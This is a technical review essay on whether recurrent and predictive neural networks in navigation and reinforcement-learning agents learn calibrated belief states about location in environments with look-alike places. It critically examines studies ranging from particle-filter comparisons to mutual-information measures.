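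For this task the network has 100 extra outputs, one per enclosure, whose values are probabilities that add up to one. Early in a trial, the probability is spread across many enclosures. Further contacts narrow the set until one enclosure remains. Kanitscheider and Fiete suggest reading these outputs as a belief about which enclosure the agent is in.

A spread-out output alone doesn't prove this, since it could come from a single stored guess, as with the hallway signs. But with 100 candidates, a network that kept only a guess and a confidence score would have to start almost from scratch whenever its guess was wrong. The trained network's near-perfect final accuracy suggests that it keeps evidence about the alternatives. The comparison with filters covered accuracy but not probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the network weights those alternatives correctly.

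Kanitscheider and Fiete compared the network with particle filters that also had to work out which enclosure the rat was in. They judged that it performed about as well as a filter with 10,000 particles. A reviewer of *Training recurrent networks* (2017) for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, read the graph as showing a match with 4,000 particles. The same reviewer wondered whether some enclosures were similar enough that a filter could locate the rat well without identifying the right enclosure.

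Even 10,000 particles come to only 100 per enclosure when divided equally, so redrawing can discard the true enclosure. The 10,000-particle filter did sometimes settle too early on a wrong enclosure, while the network took longer to settle and was more accurate. The network's advantage in identification may therefore partly reflect the filter's shortage of particles, and matching this filter is a weaker achievement than matching the ideal one.

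The network's 256 units carry only 512 numbers from step to step, while the particle filter's 10,000 particles need at least 30,000 to store two coordinates and an enclosure label each. But these counts exclude the information about the walls that each system has in advance. The particle filter reads the wall coordinates from a stored list, whereas the network has learned them over 250,000 trials and can store them in the more than 260,000 adjustable weights between its hidden units.

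### Enclosures the network has never met

In the novel enclosures, the network could not get the layout from its weights or a stored list. Its location error was about 50% higher than that of a particle filter given the correct geometry from the start. But its error was far lower than that of path integration, and lower than that of a simple Bayesian filter that used only the general distribution of locations across enclosures.

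It is hard to tell how good this result is, because Kanitscheider and Fiete did not compare the network with an ideal filter that also had to discover the walls as it went. Even that filter would do worse than one that knew the layout, so the 50% reflects both the unavoidable effect of not knowing the layout and any shortcomings of the network. They did not include the single-hypothesis filter in this comparison either, so the argument from its failure applies only to the familiar enclosure.

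To locate itself in a new enclosure, the network has to retain something about where it met the walls. Kanitscheider and Fiete tested for this in the network trained on novel enclosures, which had not been trained to tell enclosures apart. They froze its input and recurrent weights, ran it in the 100 enclosures of the other task, and retrained only the readout, a linear classifier, to identify which enclosure it was in. Late in each trial, the classifier was right close to 85% of the time, against 1% by chance.

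They call this separation a simple form of spontaneous map-building. A NIPS reviewer reasonably objected that the network might need only some features that identify each enclosure. Seven independent yes-or-no features can distinguish 128 enclosures, and they could be as crude as whether the space is wide or whether one side bulges. A map should also let someone predict where the walls are, which the classifier didn't test. The result shows that the memory holds information about layout, but not how much of the floor plan it contains.

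The activity of individual hidden units supports the same conclusion. Many were most active in particular parts of an enclosure, kept the same pattern when the rat took a different path, and had a different pattern in another enclosure. A network trained in only one enclosure showed no such stable patterns in new ones, so they depend on what the network learned from varied enclosures. Kanitscheider and Fiete compare these units to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place, although another NIPS reviewer thought the patterns looked unlike those in rodents. The patterns are limited evidence about uncertainty because they average a unit's activity over many visits to each true location, which hides how certain the network's estimate was on any one visit.

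It is also unclear how far the ability extends, because the novel enclosures all came from the same distribution as the training ones, with ten corners and similar sizes. All three reviewers asked whether the network would work in enclosures that differed much more, and two of them questioned whether it had learned a general solution. Kanitscheider and Fiete attribute its success with so few contacts to strong priors learned from similar enclosures.

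### How many numbers the memory uses

A complete belief about both location and layout can be enormous. Kanitscheider and Fiete explain in their review that a joint distribution over the agent's position, its orientation and K landmark coordinates, with M possible values for each variable, has M³⁺ᴷ entries. With ten values per variable and ten landmark coordinates, that is ten trillion entries, so a network with 512 numbers must be using some kind of summary.

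Kanitscheider and Fiete estimated the size of the summary by measuring the dimension of the hidden activity, which is roughly the number of independent ways it varies. One common method, described by Voigts and colleagues, counts how many recorded states lie within a given distance of one another. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the states lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the count grows as the distance raised to the power of the dimension, so the estimated dimension need not be a whole number.

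The dimension was 5.5 for the network trained in one familiar enclosure. That is more than the two numbers needed for a location, which is consistent with the finding that the memory also tracks uncertainty. But the dimension doesn't show what form the uncertainty takes, because one elongated peak and two round peaks of fixed size both require five numbers. The elongated peak needs two for the mean and three for the covariance, while the round peaks need two coordinates each and one number for the odds between them.

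The network trained on 100 familiar enclosures had almost the same dimension, 5.6. Storing many enclosures need not raise the dimension, though Kanitscheider and Fiete found the result surprising. A hundred separate sheets of paper are still two-dimensional, and the network could similarly keep a separate region of activity for each enclosure. The memory might need more dimensions while several enclosures are still possible, but a single figure for the whole network can't show whether it uses them.

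The network trained on novel enclosures had an estimated dimension of 8.5. The increase makes sense, since its memory has to hold layout information that the other two networks could keep in their weights. But the random distances from the centre to the ten corners are already ten numbers, and the rat's location adds more. If that figure is accurate, the memory can hold only a partial or simplified version of the floor plan, perhaps just the parts that help correct the estimate of the rat's location.

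## Two identical hallways: agents trained to predict what they will see

Kanitscheider and Fiete gave their network the true location at every training step. In 2018, Guo and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained recurrent networks only to predict what an agent would see, without ever giving them its location. After training, they looked for the agent's location in the networks' memory. Any location information they found there was a by-product of learning to predict.

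The agent moved at random and earned no reward. The network received the agent's images and moves but never chose an action. These experiments can therefore show what the network's memory contains, but not whether an agent would act on its uncertainty.

### Why predicting views can teach location

Suppose again that hallway A ends at a red door and hallway B at a blue one. The probability that the agent will see red if it walks to the exit equals the probability that it is in A. A network can't get the first number right after every history unless it keeps the evidence for the second. More generally, for any sequence of actions a₁…aₖ,

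P(o | η, a₁…aₖ) = Σₓ b(x) P(o | x, a₁…aₖ)

where o is the view after the last action, η is the history so far and b is the correct belief. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the belief, so with enough different forecasts one can solve for the belief itself, as long as the places lead to sufficiently different views. Guo and colleagues took this idea from work on predictive state representations, which describe the state of the world by the probabilities of future observations under given actions.

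If two places never lead to different views, an agent can't distinguish them by predicting what it will see. This is true of the three doors in the ring that repeats every two cells, which even an ideal filter couldn't tell apart.

The forecasts also have to reach far enough ahead. Suppose the agent passes a worn sign 20 steps before the exit. The images in both hallways are the same until the door comes into view, so a network that predicts one step ahead benefits from remembering the sign only just before the door appears. A network that predicts up to 30 steps ahead benefits much earlier. If the door will appear in 20 steps and stay in view, 11 of the 30 possible forecasts already include it.

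### Three training objectives

All the networks had the same front end. A convolutional network turned each image into a list of numbers z. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, then combined z with the last action and the previous memory to produce the new memory h. The training objectives differed in how the network had to use h.

The first was next-frame prediction, in which the network received h and the agent's next action and generated the next image pixel by pixel. Guo and colleagues point out that this method can represent only the mean of the possible images. If the door about to appear is red with probability 0.8 and blue with probability 0.2, the best single image has a purplish door, 80% red and 20% blue.

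Averaging an image of a red door with one of a blue door loses less information than averaging two coordinates, because the exact shade of purple gives the odds of each color. This may be why next-frame prediction could still teach a network something about uncertainty. The shade becomes ambiguous if a third hallway has a purple door, because an even chance of red or blue then produces the same image as certainty about purple.

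*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging more directly, in a simulated pair of rooms where a doorway sends the agent to one of two destinations with equal probability. Predictors that output a single point at first merged the destinations, while a predictor that output a distribution produced separate futures for each. In route planning, the distribution predictor succeeded 37% of the time and the two point predictors 33% and 11%. An agent that planned for one destination would arrive there only half the time. The gap between 37% and 33% is about as large as the variation between training runs, so these scores don't establish that the distribution predictor plans better than the stronger point predictor. The uncertainty in this test was also about a future random event, whereas in the hallways it is about where the agent already is.

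Guo and colleagues' second objective was contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which avoids generating an image. At each step the training procedure takes two encoded images: the true view k steps later, z⁺, and a view picked at random from the same batch of data, z⁻. A classifier receives the memory and one of these images, and outputs the probability f that the image is the true future. The loss is

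−log f(z⁺) − log(1 − f(z⁻))

If the memory contained nothing about the future, the best output would be ½ for every image, with a loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.386 nats. With useful information in the memory, the loss can fall below this. The best possible classifier satisfies

f(z) / (1 − f(z)) = p(z | h) / p(z)

so it learns how much more likely a view is after this particular history than in general. Suppose red and blue doors each make up 1% of all views, and the memory puts the odds at 80/20 for the view at the exit. The classifier should give odds of 80 to 1 that a red door is the true future and 20 to 1 that a blue door is. Both possibilities survive, with the right ratio between them and no purple door.

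But the network has little incentive to keep that ratio. If it forgot the sign and gave both doors odds of 50 to 1, its loss would rise by only about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.193 nats if it had to output the probability of each colour. Most randomly chosen views aren't exit doors, so the classifier can reject them without knowing which hallway the agent is in.

Guo and colleagues introduced the third objective, CPC|Action, which also supplies the actions between now and the predicted view. A second GRU starts from the memory, receives those actions in order, and passes its result to the classifier. Without the actions, the forecast has to average over everywhere the agent might go. If a random walker reaches the exit in time only one time in ten, 80/20 odds of red or blue become an 8% chance of seeing red and a 2% chance of seeing blue, so there is much less to gain from remembering the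 sign. For plain CPC, the researchers kept the second GRU but fed it a constant in place of the actions, so the comparison isolates the value of knowing the actions.

The method is still in use. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) applies an action-conditioned version to improve the accuracy of a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions.

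### The decoder and the main comparison

Guo and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's true position and heading from its memory. Because they divided position and heading into discrete bins, the classifier could assign probability to two places at once, which a decoder that outputs coordinates could not do.

The main comparison covered four environments, one with hilly terrain, in DeepMind Lab, a suite of simulated 3D worlds that the agent sees in first person. With all three objectives, the decoder could recover position and heading from the agent's memory. In the visually complex environments, CPC did best when it predicted many steps ahead, up to 30, and was given the agent's actions. CPC|Action also needed less computation than next-frame prediction because it didn't have to generate images. The comparison used only two random seeds, so small differences between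 the methods could be due to chance.

In this comparison, the decoder also received the agent's starting position, so the memory needed to supply only the displacement since the start. A good path integrator could do that while holding a single hypothesis about position. High accuracy here is evidence that the memory tracks displacement, but not that it can handle an unknown start. The two tests below address that question.

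### Finding a place in a gridworld

The simpler test used a square grid room with walls around the edge. At each step the agent randomly moved forward or backward one cell or made a quarter turn. It saw a five-by-five square of cells centred on itself. Guo and colleagues trained a CPC|Action network to predict 30 steps ahead and published snapshots of the decoded distribution from one episode.

At the start, the decoder spread its probability over many positions and headings. The agent saw only empty floor for the next 30 steps, but the set of candidates still shrank, because from some starting positions the agent's moves would have been impossible or would have brought a wall into view.

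How quickly this works depends on the size of the room. In a room with 11 free cells along each side, an agent that sees no wall must be at least three cells from every wall, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 cells. With four possible headings, there are 196 candidates. If the agent then moves three cells forward and still sees no wall, it can't be in the first three of the seven rows, counting in the direction it moved. That leaves 4 × 7 = 28 cells for each heading, or 112 candidates, even though every image has been identical.

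When the top wall came into view at step 32, the decoded distribution narrowed to three neighbouring states. Seeing a wall ahead shows how far the agent is from that side of the room but not where it is along the wall, which is probably why some ambiguity remained. The agent needed about 20 more steps to resolve it. The decoded location was certain at step 52 and still certain at step 105.

The slow narrowing before step 32 is stronger evidence than the sudden change at the wall, because a single-hypothesis filter that resets at landmarks would also produce the sudden change. A blank memory would decode the same way at step 30 as at step 1, so this memory must have retained something about the agent's earlier moves.

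The uncertainty in this room is also fairly simple to represent. For any given heading, the remaining candidate positions are equally likely and form a rectangle, which four numbers can describe. A network could track them through the whole episode by storing how far the agent had travelled in each direction without seeing a wall. It wouldn't need to keep separate hypotheses in different parts of the room or give them unequal weights.

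Guo and colleagues didn't compare the decoder's output with exact probabilities, which would have been easy to calculate. The 11-by-11 room has only 484 combinations of cell and heading, and an ideal filter could compute the probability of each at every step. The comparison would have shown whether the final certainty was justified. A square room with identical walls looks the same after a quarter turn, so the agent could identify the top wall only if its view kept a fixed orientation or the walls differed in some way. If neither was true, a filter would have kept four candidates indefinitely, and the decoder's single peak would have been wrong.

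### Two hallways in DeepMind Lab

The hallway test put the agent in one of two identical hallways in a 3D world. This time Guo and colleagues did not give the decoder the starting position, so it had to infer the location from the agent's memory alone. While the agent was inside, the decoder assigned probability to both hallways. When the agent could see out, the probability shifted to the correct hallway.

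The second half of the result shows that training on prediction alone led the network to register which hallway the agent was in once the view outside made this clear. The two peaks beforehand don't show that the memory held two hypotheses and then discarded one, because a good decoder would produce two peaks whether the memory was weighted, blank or committed.

The training objective does not favor networks that keep track of their uncertainty about which hallway they are in. A predictive network should give each of the two possible exit views a probability of one half. It could do this by storing a 50/50 belief about its position in memory, or it could have learned, in its fixed weights, that agents in such hallways come out on each side half the time. Either way, it would make the same predictions and have the same loss.

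The hallways also contained no partial evidence about which one the agent was in, so the correct odds stayed even until they jumped to certainty. One or two unreliable signs along the way would have created points where the memory should hold uneven odds, such as 80/20. Without such points, the result is almost no evidence about whether the network weights its hypotheses correctly.

Guo and colleagues presented their evidence on uncertainty mainly as example pictures. These show the shape of a decoded distribution, but a few of them can't establish whether its probabilities are right. Guo and colleagues ran no calibration test and, as in the gridworld, had no exact belief to compare with. They state that the representations encode the agent's uncertainty. A more cautious reading is that the representations preserve enough information for a separately trained decoder to produce sensible-looking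 uncertainty.

### A room that was only nearly symmetric

In another test, the agent was in a nearly symmetric room, and the decoded distribution put probability symmetrically on matching places on opposite sides. This looks like the earlier result but means something different, because this time faint moving lights gave the agent a way to tell the sides apart.

An ideal filter that could use the lights would have concentrated its probability on one side. If the lights fully identified the side, the even split between the two sides came from the memory or the decoder. In the hallways, an even split could come entirely from the fact that they look the same.

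The network may have missed the lights because they did little to improve its predictions. In next-frame prediction, a faint light slightly changes only a few pixels. In CPC, the classifier can usually tell the true future from a random view without it. Guo and colleagues note that next-frame prediction is better at capturing detail, which is consistent with this explanation. But a network trained to generate images can still miss small or dim features if they barely affect its error.

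So a two-peaked decoding can reflect either a good memory or a poor one. To tell which, an experimenter has to know which cues were available and how reliable they were.

### Objects the memory keeps

Guo and colleagues also asked whether the memory held the positions of objects in the environment. It held them mainly when touching an object teleported the agent elsewhere. They concluded that the network was better at capturing objects with a larger effect on the agent's future observations.

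A network that forgets the position of an ordinary object that takes up 2% of the view will get at most a few per cent of the next image wrong, and only when the object is in sight. If it forgets the position of a teleporter, it can get the entire next image wrong, and every image after that until it infers its new location.

Predictive training should therefore teach a network to track some uncertainties more than others. It strongly encourages the network to track which hallway the agent is in when the exits look very different, but only weakly encourages it to track which hallway contains a small lamp. An ideal filter over the full state of the world would track both. The uncertainties the network learns to track also may not be the ones that matter for the agent's task. A small key might decide whether the agent can reach its goal, yet a network that forgot the key would mispredict only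 a few pixels.

Besides the training objective, a network's architecture can influence what it retains. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next step of random walks on a grid. The best prediction required only part of the information in the walker's position and the elapsed time, but the transformers represented both anyway. The paper attributes this to the architecture, since a transformer's attention mechanism can easily recover position from past moves. Recurrent networks reached the same loss and also had to track position, but never represented it as separate coordinates. A detail that doesn't improve prediction may survive if the network can keep it easily, as it can with two coordinates. Remembering a whole room of objects seen in passing is presumably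 harder.

### Prediction compared with direct supervision

*Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, by Moreno, Humplik and colleagues, is another DeepMind study from the same period. It compared memories trained in different ways inside agents that acted and earned rewards. One of its environments was MiniPacman, a 15-by-19 maze where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts but sees only the five-by-five area around it.

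One agent had the true state of the whole maze as an additional training target. A second instead learned to reconstruct its sequence of observations, without access to the true state. A third learned from reward alone. After training, Moreno and colleagues fitted a new image-generating model to each agent's memory and measured how well it predicted the full maze. Predictions were by far the best from the memory of the agent trained on the true state, followed by the agent trained on observations and then the reward-only agent.

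The first result is unsurprising because training had put the answer into the memory, as it had with Kanitscheider and Fiete's network. The gap between the other two is more informative because neither agent had seen the true state. It supports Guo and colleagues' view that prediction teaches a network about the hidden parts of its world. But observation training fell well short of direct supervision, and Moreno and colleagues suggested that current techniques might provide too weak a signal to form a strong belief. Observation training also improved the agents' rewards only modestly.

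Moreno and colleagues displayed the uncertainty in two ways, as a map of entropy and as samples of the whole maze. The map shows how uncertain each pixel is on its own. If one ghost is equally likely to be in either of two cells, both cells have an entropy of one bit. They have the same entropy if each independently has a 50% chance of containing a ghost, although then there could be two ghosts or none. Samples distinguish these cases because in the first, every sample contains exactly one ghost. The samples from the supervised agent's memory were more consistent with the true state than those from the reward-only agent's.

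The same problem can arise within a belief. In their second environment, Numpad, a rolling robot must step on numbered tiles in a partly hidden order, where each tile is next to the previous one. Its belief network gave a separate distribution for each step in the order. If the evidence showed that the order could only begin "1 then 2" or "2 then 1", those distributions together would put half the probability on "1 then 1" and "2 then 2", which the task never uses. A location decoder would make the same mistake if it treated position and heading as independent in a corridor where each possible position went with a different heading.

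MiniPacman is only an indirect test of aliasing, though, because the agent's uncertainty in the published examples is about ghosts and food outside its view, not about which of two similar places it is in.

### Comparing memory with the exact belief

More recent studies often begin with a small world in which the exact belief is known. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites the work of Guo and colleagues as one example of learned counterparts to belief states, but it specifies the process that generates its data, computes the exact belief, and then checks whether a transformer has learned it.

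In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used exact beliefs to compare predictive training with training on reward alone. One of their tasks, Tiger, closely resembles the two hallways with worn signs, though none of the tasks is a maze with lookalike places. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door, or take a small penalty to listen for the tiger and get an unreliable clue.

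The predictive agents had a recurrent network followed by a small bottleneck layer, trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. A separate part of the agent used the bottleneck's output to choose actions. The reward-only agents had the same layers but no predictive training.

Kuo and colleagues trained one model to map the agent's internal state to the exact belief, as an ordinary decoder does, and another to map the belief back to the internal state. The second mapping detects extra history in the internal state, such as a stored list of signs. The list "A, B" can't be recovered from even odds, because "B, A" and no signs at all also give even odds. Both mappings should succeed only if the memory is equivalent to the belief. They also checked that an agent would earn similar rewards after its states had gone through each mapping.

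In a simple gambling task with two slot machines, the first mapping worked well even for untrained recurrent layers, because an untrained layer can preserve a jumbled record of the history from which a powerful enough decoder can calculate the belief. After training, the bottleneck of the predictive agents generally came closest to the exact belief in both directions, ahead of the recurrent layers of both the predictive and the reward-only agents.

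This weakens the case that Guo and colleagues found beliefs in their networks. They decoded the memory of a recurrent layer in one direction only. Their hallway and gridworld results would look the same if that layer held a long, untidy record of recent views and moves, and the decoder had learned to work out the possible locations from it.

Kuo and colleagues do provide better evidence that prediction is a good way to learn a belief. Both kinds of agent earned close to the best possible reward on most tasks, but only the predictive agents did so in the hardest version of Tiger, where the tiger moved and the clues were least reliable. The predictive agents also did better under new conditions. When agents trained on the moving-tiger task with 70% reliable clues were tested with 80% reliable ones, the predictive agents scored −15.9 on average, and the reward-only agents scored −25.6. Representing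 the odds compactly might help an agent adapt, but these scores don't prove that it caused the difference.

### Lookalike rooms in newer predictive models

Recent work on predictive models in buildings with look-alike places has mostly measured how accurately the models represent places, rather than whether they assign the right probability to each possible position. Yu and colleagues built perhaps the closest successor to the hallway test. Their simulated building has two visually identical rooms that partly overlap, and two doors in the shared area that lead to different rooms. A few coloured flags serve as landmarks.

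Their results give further reason to distinguish predicting the next image from encoding location. They tried three ways of supplying information about the agent's own movement. In the aliased building, all three reduced the error in predicting the next image by almost the same amount, between 41.8% and 43.0%. But across their three simulated environments, only the most elaborate method, a brain-inspired path integrator, consistently improved how accurately a decoder could recover the agent's position. The other two sometimes made it less accurate.

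The decoder in that study outputs a single pair of coordinates, so it can't show that the agent might be in either of two rooms. The reported position error may therefore include justified uncertainty as well as real mistakes.

*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model whose memory has a probabilistic meaning by design. The model gives each recognisable view several hidden states, called clones. Two places that look identical can then have separate clones that produce the same view but lead to different neighbours. The model learns which clones lead to which using only images and moves.

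One of their environments is a four-by-four room where each cell shows one of four handwritten digits, and each digit appears in four cells. Another has two overlapping rooms with 87 cells in total and a three-by-three patch that looks the same in both. The agent explores at random and never receives its position. After training, the researchers worked out which clone the model assigned to each step of a new episode. In all four environments, the clone's usual cell was the agent's true cell at least 95% of the time.

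This is strong evidence that the model learned to separate places that look alike, but it reveals little about uncertainty along the way. Nikzad and colleagues used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely sequence of hidden states for an entire episode. It can use a distinctive view at step 50 to infer where the agent was at step 10. At step 10 itself, the correct belief might still have been split between two rooms, but the finished path would not show this.

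During training, the model updates a score for every clone at each step, using the views and moves so far. Dividing these scores by their total gives a belief over clones, and adding up the clones that belong to each cell would turn this into a belief over places. Each environment has between 16 and 87 cells, few enough that an ideal filter could compute the exact belief at every step for comparison.

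## Agents trained only by reward: T-mazes and the mountain hike

An agent trained only by reward receives a number after each move and isn't trained to predict its true location or upcoming images. Its memory needs to hold its location only if that helps it collect more reward. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether such agents still come to carry information about the correct belief. They used small worlds with known rules, computed the belief alongside the agent, and measured how strongly the memory depended on it as training went on.

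Their agents used Q-learning. The network estimates Q(η, a), the most future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a after history η. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, where γ is slightly below one. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(η′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The true Q-values depend on the history only through the belief, so a network that stored the belief could compute them all. It might also manage with less.

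### The T-maze

The T-maze is a corridor with a junction at the far end, where a treasure lies either up or down. The agent sees which side at its starting cell and nowhere else. Every corridor cell after that looks the same, and the agent doesn't learn its position until it sees the junction. The agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall. With a 50-step corridor and γ = 0.98, the best possible return is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46.

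In the basic version, moves always succeed. The agent can count its steps from a known start, so the correct belief always puts probability 1 on a single cell and a single treasure side. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses a T-maze to show that the probability of each treasure side stays at one half for an agent that keeps only its recent history. In Lambrechts and colleagues' maze, such an agent would also lose count of its steps.

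A second version makes the agent's position uncertain by moving it in a random direction on 30% of steps. If the agent tries to go right, it advances 77.5% of the time, bumps into a wall and stays put 15% of the time, and moves back 7.5% of the time. Each attempt gains 0.7 cells on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. After 50 attempts, the correct belief is therefore centred near cell 35, with a standard deviation of about 4 cells. An ideal filter can compute this belief exactly because the maze has so few cells.

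This belief is wide but has only one peak. Many places in the T-maze look alike, but the agent never has to distinguish between two distant ones because it starts from a known position.

### The mountain hike

The hiker starts at a known point near one corner of a square map, 2 units on each side, and tries to reach a summit near the opposite corner. Each move covers 0.1 units, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hiker observes only its altitude relative to the summit, with an error of 0.1. All points on a contour line have the same altitude, so a single reading doesn't identify the hiker's position. Its reward is the true relative altitude, which is negative, so it does best by climbing quickly and staying on high ground. Because position is continuous, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the correct belief with a particle filter.

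In the harder version, the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts out facing north, south, east or west and doesn't know which. This is much closer to the case of identical hallways. After five forward moves, the agent should be about 0.5 units north of the start if it faced north, or 0.5 units east if it faced east. Those points are 0.71 units apart, while movement noise has spread each peak in the distribution over the agent's position by only about 0.11. If the agent faced south or west, it would soon reach the edge of the map, which adds two more peaks near the corner.

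The altitude readings then change the odds. If two candidate points differ in altitude by 0.2, a reading that exactly matches one favours it by e², or about 7 to 1. The correct belief can therefore have several peaks with unequal weights, which the two-hallway test did not require.

### Mutual information between memory and belief

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a memory h and a belief b, it is

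I(h; b) = E[log p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

averaged over many steps and episodes. It is zero if the memory is unrelated to the belief. When there is a finite set of possible beliefs, it can't exceed their entropy, which reflects how many different beliefs the agent meets and how often. In the basic 50-step T-maze, every single belief is certain, but there are 102 of them (51 cells times two treasure sides). A good agent meets them equally often, so the maximum is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits.

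The probabilities in the formula are unknown, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the result. It gives a score T to each pair of a memory and a belief. Some pairs come from the same step, and others are shuffled, with the memory from one step and the belief from another. Training maximises

E[T] over true pairs − log E[eᵀ] over shuffled pairs

Suppose there are two equally common beliefs, and the memory always distinguishes them. An ideal scoring network assigns ln 2 to a matching pair and a very large negative number to any other. Half the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the second term is log(½ × 2) = 0, and the estimate is ln 2, or one bit. A worse scoring network gives a lower estimate, so the method gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

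They compared five recurrent designs: the LSTM, the GRU, the simpler minimal gated unit (MGU), and two cells built to hold a value for a long time, the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) and a variant called the nBRC. They trained each design four times.

### More information, more reward

Mutual information and return rose during training. In the 50-step maze, the best agents reached about 6.5 of the possible 6.67 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. In a 100-step maze, the best agents reached about 7.0 of the possible 7.66 bits. With random moves, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits. In the Varying Mountain Hike, return rose steeply as mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

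| Environment | Correct belief about position | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | One certain cell | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | One certain cell | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | One wide peak | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain hike | One peak at the start | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | Four possible directions, so several peaks | 0.60 | 0.62 |

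These correlations pool measurements from all five designs and from the whole of training. Any two quantities that improve with training will be correlated, so the figures don't show that information about the belief caused the higher returns. Within a single design, the correlation is often weaker. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the linear correlation was 0.67 for the LSTM but only 0.30 for the MGU.

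Mutual information could also rise only because the agent's behaviour changes. An untrained agent that stays near the start meets few different beliefs, so mutual information must be low however good its memory is. To check for this, Lambrechts and colleagues also measured the GRU's memory while the agent acted completely at random, which keeps the mix of histories the same throughout training. Mutual information still rose, so training must have changed the memory itself, not only where the agent went.

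### Information the task doesn't need

To test whether the network kept everything it observed, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four numbers that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each number at every step. As training went on, the GRU held less information about the belief over these numbers and more about the belief over the maze or mountain. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

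With four drifting numbers in the T-maze, the GRU's memory still shared more bits with the irrelevant belief than with the relevant one. This could happen without the network tracking the numbers over time. The correct estimate of a drifting number soon settles into 62% of the latest reading plus 38% of the previous estimate, so a memory that held only the latest reading would already share a lot of information with that estimate.

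The BRC was an exception in the T-maze. Its information about the irrelevant belief didn't fall even with one drifting number. With four drifting numbers, its information about the maze didn't rise, and it never reached a near-optimal return. Training by reward therefore tends to produce selective forgetting in these networks but doesn't guarantee it.

### Locations that call for the same action

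An agent can play the T-maze perfectly without knowing where in the corridor it is. The correct action is to move right in all 49 corridor cells, and the agent can see the junction when it gets there, so it only needs to remember which side the treasure is on. A memory that held the side and the current observation would share about 1.3 bits with the belief.

The successful networks had 5 bits or more. The treasure's side accounts for at most one of these, so at least 4 bits must concern position. Q-learning probably explains this. The correct value of moving right is 1.49 at the first corridor cell and 3.92 at the last, because the last cell is closer to the treasure. A network that didn't distinguish the cells would estimate the same value for all of them, and training would keep correcting that estimate. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires more information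 from the history than the best policy does.

Merging matters more for decoding when the agent really is unsure where it is. Suppose a robot could be on any of three identical floors. Its charger is ten steps to the left on the fourth and fifth floors, and ten steps to the right on the seventh. Two sets of clues are equally common:

| | Fourth floor | Fifth floor | Seventh floor | Chance that left is correct |
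|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief after clues 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Correct belief after clues 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perfect decoder, if the memory merges them | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The robot should go left in both cases, and each action has the same value in both, so it loses nothing by storing the same memory for both. The decoder then shows three well-calibrated peaks, but with the wrong odds between the fourth and fifth floors every time. This would look like a defective belief, even though the robot acts as well as it would with an ideal filter.

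Suppose the fifth-floor charger is now 30 steps away. If reaching the charger gives a reward of 1, a wrong turn gives none and γ is 0.98, the value of going left is 0.54 after the first set of clues and 0.41 after the second. The value of going right is 0.25 in both cases. A policy can still treat the two sets of clues the same, since left is best after both, but a Q-network must now distinguish them to predict the value of going left accurately.

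Merging the two floors is safe only if they remain interchangeable for the rest of the trip. If the robot later reaches a fork where it must turn left on the fourth floor but right on the fifth, it will need the clues it discarded, unless the fork itself looks different on the two floors.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) also shows that acting and estimating value require different information. In a test world called Discrete Cube, a description that kept only the direction of the goal along each axis was enough to choose good actions. A description that kept the distances preserved the value but led to worse control because it lacked the directions.

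Some evidence also suggests that directly training a policy organises a network by action. In an idealised cliff-walking gridworld, *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) averaged the activity in a network's action-selection layer over all states with the same best action. After training, these averages formed an evenly spaced pattern, with one point per action. This result covers only the layer that picks the move, so earlier layers or a recurrent memory could still distinguish the states.

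Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from agents that learn a policy directly, and from agents with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. The merging example is a reason to doubt this for the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics tend to represent the dynamics of the same environment differently, so finding a location belief in the critic doesn't establish that the actor has one.

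### What a high figure leaves open

Mutual information doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, a workshop version of the study, that smooth, reversible transformations leave it unchanged. This is useful because nobody knows in advance what code a network will use. But a memory that stored 20/80 whenever the correct odds were 80/20 would have the same mutual information as one that stored the odds correctly. Mutual information can't show whether the reversed odds are a mistake, because that depends on how the rest of the agent uses them.

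The total also doesn't show which information the memory lacks. In the 50-step T-maze, position alone accounts for 5.67 bits, so a memory that held the agent's exact position but not the treasure's would exceed 5 bits, and the agent would still have to guess at the junction. In the Varying Mountain Hike, a memory might represent only the most likely direction and still share several bits with the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues didn't decode the belief's separate peaks or compare their weights with the particle filter's, so their strongest test of location uncertainty doesn't show whether the agent keeps several hypotheses.

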